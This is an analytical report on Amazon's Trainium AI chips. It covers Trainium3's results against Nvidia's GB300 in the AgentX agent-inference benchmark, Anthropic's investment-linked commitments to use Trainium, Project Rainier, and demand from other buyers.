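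So whether Trainium2 suits a buyer depends on the buyer's workload. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, is an important workload that needs bandwidth. Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts, which is inference. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought this explained why Anthropic, which had helped design Trainium2, wanted so many of the chips. A company that mainly trains models on existing text would have less use for cheap bandwidth.

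These are Amazon's costs, not the rental prices customers pay. AWS can pass all of its savings on to customers or keep most of them as profit, so a chip that is cheap for Amazon to own could still have been poor value for Cohere.

### Trainium3 and the AgentX benchmark

Trainium3 first appeared in a public benchmark alongside Nvidia's chips in November 2026. SemiAnalysis had launched the benchmark, AgentX, in August to measure inference for AI coding agents. It replays recorded sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. Quilici and colleagues write that the first set contained 393 anonymized sessions from SemiAnalysis's staff.

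Agents put an unusual load on a chip. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request has about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, and a system with enough memory can store its previous calculations instead of redoing them. In about 44 percent of the sessions, the agent also started short-lived helper agents, which cause sudden bursts of work. The benchmark result depends on memory, networking and scheduling software as well as on the chip.

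The November test used GLM-5.2/5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, in a 4-bit number format. The Nvidia system was a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs from an improved version of the GB200 generation. SemiAnalysis plotted tokens processed per dollar against output speed for the slowest tenth of users, since cheaper tokens usually mean slower replies.

Trainium3 did more work per dollar than the GB300 at every speed, with a peak of 2.28 times as much. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports the same peak, which its headline seems to contradict. The article does not explain what the 4 percent measures. SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning a Trainium3 at $1.05 per hour and that of a GB300 at $2.31, which is 2.2 times as much. Dividing 2.28 by 2.2 gives 1.04, so the 4 percent is almost certainly Trainium3's lead in output per chip, with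 the rest of its advantage coming from its lower cost.

The same division works for the other speeds that Faisal lists:

| Output speed, tokens per second per user | Work per dollar, Trainium3 relative to GB300 | Output per chip implied by the costs |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

At three of the four speeds, one Trainium3 did slightly less work than one GB300. This is still a strong result for Amazon, whose previous chip had about a quarter of the GB200's arithmetic speed. The 2.28 figure depends on SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, so any error in them would affect it too. Customers who rent the chips would need AWS's prices to calculate their own advantage.

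Nvidia's GB300 started replying sooner than Trainium3. At peak performance, nine in ten requests got their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. Quilici and colleagues consider 0.2 to 5 seconds normal for services of this kind, so Trainium3 was near the slow end. If both systems then generated 444 tokens at 250 per second, a request with those delays would take 3.6 seconds on the GB300 and 6.3 seconds on Trainium3. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) nevertheless calls Trainium3 "very competitive" on the total time to finish a reply, but says the delay before the first token needs work.

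Faisal reports that Amazon itself submitted the Trainium3 runs on 25 November, and SemiAnalysis labelled them an "official preview" that could change as it continued to validate them. Chen and colleagues thank Amazon's chip designers for helping to validate their experiments. Amazon's involvement is less of a concern because Nvidia and AMD engineers also contributed to AgentX, and the benchmark's code and data are public. But the figures reflect Trainium3 as set up by Amazon's own experts, which is the best case for a customer.

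The headline comparison left out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. According to Faisal, Nvidia's own results on the same dashboard show Vera Rubin producing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Chen and colleagues describe it as the only exception to Trainium3's lead. Vera Rubin is the more expensive chip, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates its cost at $3.61 per hour. To reach the 3.3-fold advantage at the estimated costs, its output per chip would have to be about 11 times that of Trainium3.

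Nvidia advertises even larger gains. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, says a token costs one thirty-fifth as much on Vera Rubin as on the GB300. Multiplying the dashboard's 3.3 by Amazon's 2.28, Trainium3's best lead over the GB300, gives a factor of only 7.5. The two results need not conflict. Companies can pick the model and speed at which their product looks best, and Amazon's figure is also a best case. Nvidia also had three months in between to improve the GB300's software.

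None of this refutes the complaints about the first two generations. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of memory, up from 96 in Trainium2, and about 70 percent more memory bandwidth. Its links and 8-bit arithmetic are twice as fast, and it accepts the 4-bit format used in the November test. Amazon added switches between the chips because direct wiring had worked less well for mixture-of-experts models, which include GLM. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2.

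Trainium3 was the first Amazon chip tested on AgentX, so the benchmark has no Trainium2 result. It also measures only language model inference. Even a Trainium2 result would not have settled Cohere's complaint if the company was training a model, or Stability AI's if it was generating images.

### Training software in late 2026

Trainium's software had been weakest for training. Chen and Patel call converting GPU code for the old software "a massive turnoff". In October 2026, they found its replacement, TorchNeuron, much better but still far less mature than CUDA.

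The SemiAnalysis engineers enjoyed using TorchNeuron, though they ran into a couple of bugs. They preferred Amazon's profiler, the tool that shows where a program spends its time, to Nvidia's and AMD's. Amazon was using up to 80,000 processor cores to test its software automatically, and its team was using coding agents to improve the software quickly.

Trainium3's cores can act separately or in groups. Most researchers would rather program one large device than several small ones, but when the chip went on sale, programmers could combine at most two cores. AWS planned to let them combine eight by the middle of 2026, according to Patel and colleagues. Amazon had first served its most expert users, the specialists at Amazon and Anthropic, who preferred the smaller groups.

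TorchNeuron also runs on Trainium2, so a customer who rents that chip today may get noticeably better performance from it than Cohere could in July 2025, when PyTorch users still depended on the older connector.

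## What Anthropic and other large buyers did

A company's choice of which chips to rent is evidence about their quality, because it can test them on its own models and loses money if it chooses badly. By 2026 Anthropic was using over a million Trainium2 chips, which is hard to explain if the chip was simply bad. But the choice also depends on price, what else the seller offers and what is available elsewhere, and Amazon, which supplied the chips, was one of Anthropic's largest investors.

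### Amazon's investments and the duty to use its chips

Anthropic agreed early on to use Amazon's chips as part of their partnership. The first two rows below are based on Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, and the others on Amazon's announcements in November 2024 and April 2026.

| Date | Amazon's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion, expandable to $4 billion | Makes AWS its primary cloud provider |
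| March 2024 | Expands the partnership | Commits to using Trainium and Inferentia |
| November 2024 | Another $4 billion | Makes AWS its primary training partner; will train and deploy future models on Trainium and Inferentia |
| April 2026 | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Will spend over $100 billion on AWS technologies in ten years |

The April 2026 agreement gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity (data centers are often measured by the electricity they can draw). It covers Graviton processors and Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option on later Trainium generations.

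EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives more exact figures from the two companies' filings. By 30 June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, with another $15 billion still available. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that would cover only 30 percent of the $110 billion, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

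The early commitments are weak evidence about the chips. In November 2024 Trainium2 was not yet on general sale, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so an investor offering $8 billion had a lot of bargaining power. The 2026 agreement is better evidence because Anthropic had by then used Trainium2 on a large scale for months, and its annualized revenue was over $30 billion. It would have been unlikely to sign up for two more generations if it had found the chip unusable. Still, Amazon invested another $5 billion the same day and made a further $20 billion depend on "certain commercial milestones", which it did not describe.

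Amazon also had a reason to offer Anthropic unusually good terms. It valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026, more than ten times what it had invested (Bishop, 2026, *Who’s getting Anthropic’s compute spending?*). If cheap chips help Anthropic grow, Amazon gains as a shareholder even if it earns little on the chips. Neither company's announcement of the April agreement gives a price per chip, so Anthropic's purchases can't show whether Trainium was good value at the price Cohere would have paid.

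### Project Rainier

In December 2024, AWS put Trainium2 on general sale and announced Project Rainier, a cluster of the chips for Anthropic. On 30 October 2025, Jassy told investors that the cluster was online, spanned several US data centers and contained nearly 500,000 chips, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). He said Anthropic was training the next version of Claude on it and would be using 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year.

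Anthropic did reach a million Trainium2 chips, but possibly not on time or not all within Rainier. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude", but did not say how many were at each site. Amazon's announcement the same day still described Rainier as having nearly half a million. Amazon may have repeated the figure from the launch, or the rest may be elsewhere in AWS. Neither announcement gives a count for the end of December 2025.

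In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described three AWS campuses nearing completion, with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. The buildings looked finished from above, but the analysts doubted they were earning meaningful revenue yet. The project was short of working hardware because too many Trainium systems were failing during assembly, a problem the analysts considered fairly standard for a new product.

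Amazon says Anthropic uses Rainier to train Claude, run it for customers and develop future versions. Training is the more informative use, because Trainium's software had been weakest there. Anthropic's use shows that experts could train a leading model on Trainium2, but not how much effort it took.

A cluster this large can also make up for slower chips. At peak speed, 500,000 Trainium2 chips do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 337,000 H100s and have as much memory bandwidth as about 433,000. Anthropic could therefore have what Amazon called the largest AI cluster in the world at its launch, even if each chip was slower than an H100, as Cohere said.

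### Did Trainium make Claude slower or more expensive?

If Cohere's experience applied to Anthropic, one might expect Claude to take longer to train, reply more slowly or cost more to run.

Anthropic has not published training times for the same model on Trainium and Nvidia chips, so their training speeds are hard to compare. Anthropic might well have trained its models faster on an equal number of Nvidia's newest GPUs, but those would have cost more.

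Claude's reply speed in 2025 is also weak evidence of Trainium's performance. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Google Cloud was then handling most of Anthropic's inference on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. By April 2026 Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium2 on a large scale. It admitted that reliability and performance had suffered for many users, "especially during peak hours", and blamed growth in demand. The timing supports that explanation, because a shortage of chips affects users most when demand is highest, whereas slow chips would affect them at all hours. Anthropic responded by ordering more Trainium capacity.

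Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, includes figures on its computing costs. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion of revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Over the first half of the year, it spent $8.9 billion on computing and estimated that less than a third of that went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, so the computing needed to serve customers cost less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue.

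Trainium evidently didn't make Claude ruinously expensive to run. But these figures cover all of Anthropic's chips together, so they would look much the same even if Trainium were somewhat worse value than the others.

### Dependence on a supplier that is also an investor

The complaints also raised the possibility that Anthropic had committed to an inferior chip because it needed Amazon's money. Anthropic discusses part of this risk in its prospectus. Forlini reports that the company calls its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" because all three supply it with computing, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. They could put their own needs first in a shortage, and could learn about Anthropic's business from its use of their data centers.

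Amazon's shareholding gives it little direct control over Anthropic. It has invested through non-voting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting common stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon's influence comes more from the chips it supplies and the money it has yet to invest.

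Anthropic also spent years building software that assigns each job to Trainium, Google's TPUs, or GPUs from Nvidia or AMD, partly to keep down costs and partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Bishop puts Anthropic's computing deals at more than $750 billion, with more going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. The minimum AWS commitment is about 15 percent of that total, or about a fifth of Forlini's lower total of $542 billion to $567 billion.

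The SpaceX deals, which are for Nvidia GPUs, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $33 billion a year, compared with an average of $11 billion a year for AWS. The SpaceX figure is a maximum and the AWS figure a minimum, so the real difference may be smaller. Even so, Anthropic, Trainium's biggest customer, is clearly also a very large user of Nvidia's chips. Its purchases show that Trainium was worth using alongside other chips, but not that it could replace Nvidia's.

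By late 2026 Anthropic did not depend on Amazon alone, but leaving would still be difficult. AWS remained its primary provider for training, code written for Trainium doesn't run on other chips without more work, and Anthropic would still owe AWS the money it had committed. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments to cloud companies are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, which could reduce its profit margins if demand slows. Anthropic now plans to lease data centers itself to rely less on suppliers that compete with it.

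### Why Cohere's experience may not carry over

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agreed with Cohere about the hardware. They wrote that Trainium2 "lags Nvidia’s systems in many ways" and called it a "largely unproven chip". But they thought Anthropic's choice made sense, mainly because it invested heavily in reinforcement learning, which benefits from Trainium2's cheap memory bandwidth.

Anthropic also had a say in Trainium's design. According to Amazon, Anthropic's engineers and those at Annapurna Labs talk almost daily, about everything from fine-tuning code to the architecture of future chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues said that Trainium2 was turning into a custom chip program for Anthropic. If a Claude training job ran slowly, Anthropic could ask the designers why, rewrite the code itself and press for a change in the next generation. By contrast, Amazon staff recorded in July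 2025 that they had made only limited progress on Cohere's performance problems.

These advantages and Anthropic's scale explain how both companies could be right about Trainium2. They also make Anthropic's experience a poor guide for an ordinary customer. A company that rents a few dozen servers and uses standard software is much more like Cohere.

### Who got the Trainium2 chips

Cohere had also complained that its access to Trainium2 was very limited. Three months after Amazon recorded this complaint, Jassy said Trainium2 was "fully subscribed" and used by "a small number of very large customers", according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* (2025). He expected to accommodate more customers with Trainium3, which also interested medium-sized companies.

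Cohere most likely had difficulty because AWS had reserved most of the supply for Anthropic. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Anthropic to be the only large outside user of Trainium2 and to need considerably more chips than Amazon. AWS was also filling Rainier in the months around Cohere's complaint.

This is an inference, because no published account of the Amazon documents says that AWS turned Cohere away to supply Anthropic. The assembly problems could also have reduced the supply for everyone. Both causes probably contributed, since a production problem leaves even fewer chips for lower-priority customers.

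If Anthropic did take most of the chips, "fully subscribed" is weaker evidence of broad demand than it sounds. A product can also sell out because one customer has reserved nearly all of it, and Jassy's description of the customers suggests something closer to that.

By October 2026 demand was broader. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes Jassy as saying that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as it was installed. That count isn't limited to Trainium. When customers take nearly every accelerator, a sale shows that the chip is good enough to use at its price, but it is weak evidence of how the chip compares with Nvidia's. Still, this was a change from 2023 and early 2024, when some large AWS customers refused Amazon's chips even though they couldn't get enough GPUs.

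### Bedrock and the customers who don't choose

Amazon often cites Bedrock, its service for using AI models over the internet, as proof that customers accept Trainium. In October 2025 Jassy said Bedrock was already processing most of its tokens on Trainium. A year later, the number of tokens had grown almost 17-fold.

Bedrock customers choose a model, and AWS chooses the chip that runs it. The Information pointed this out in October 2025, but still concluded that many AWS customers don't need Nvidia's chips. That conclusion is reasonable, because customers would probably notice if replies became very slow or unreliable. But these customers haven't compared two chips and picked Trainium, and they never have to work with Neuron because AWS's engineers have already done so.

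Bedrock's use of Trainium may not be independent of Anthropic. Amazon calls Claude one of the most popular model families on the service, with over 100,000 customers. If Claude produces a large part of Bedrock's tokens, much of that use comes from the models of Anthropic, which helped design the chip. Amazon has not published a breakdown by model.

### OpenAI, smaller developers and sales outside AWS

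The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had also committed to renting a large amount of current and future Trainium capacity. OpenAI is another leading developer with the expertise to judge the chips, but like Anthropic, it has a multibillion-dollar investment and infrastructure deal with Amazon, so its commitment is also weaker evidence of their quality.

Smaller developers are closer to Cohere's position. Half a dozen people who use or work with the chips told The Information that better software was prompting such developers to consider moving more of their work to Trainium. This fits the view that software was a large part of the original problem, but the evidence is early because the developers were reported only to be considering a move.

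Trainium will face a harder test when Amazon sells it to companies that run the chips in their own data centers. Jassy said in October 2026 that he expected "a very significant business" in such sales, starting in late 2027. Amazon named no buyer, price, volume or chip generation (Ehsan, 2026, *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*). Jassy also said that a chip rented through AWS can bring in more revenue over its five or six years of use than one sold outright. Supply is limited because the leading chip companies share one manufacturer, so selling chips leaves Amazon with fewer to rent out.

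In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna Labs out of AWS into a separate organization that reports directly to Jassy and has its own profit and loss account, according to Xie and colleagues. The change could help Amazon sell Trainium to outside buyers. Buyers without Amazon's investment could compare Trainium with Nvidia's chips on price and performance alone. If they buy in quantity, their orders will be better evidence of how the chips compare than Anthropic's orders are.

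AWS is still buying heavily from Nvidia. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said in December 2026 that its Nvidia fleet was already the largest in the world and that demand was coming from "almost every single customer segment", Haranas reports. AWS plans to add 2 million more Nvidia accelerators over two years, or about 1 million a year. It installs one accelerator every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, so at that pace Nvidia would supply a little under half of them. The share will be lower if AWS speeds up its installations, which its plans to spend more in 2027 suggest it will.
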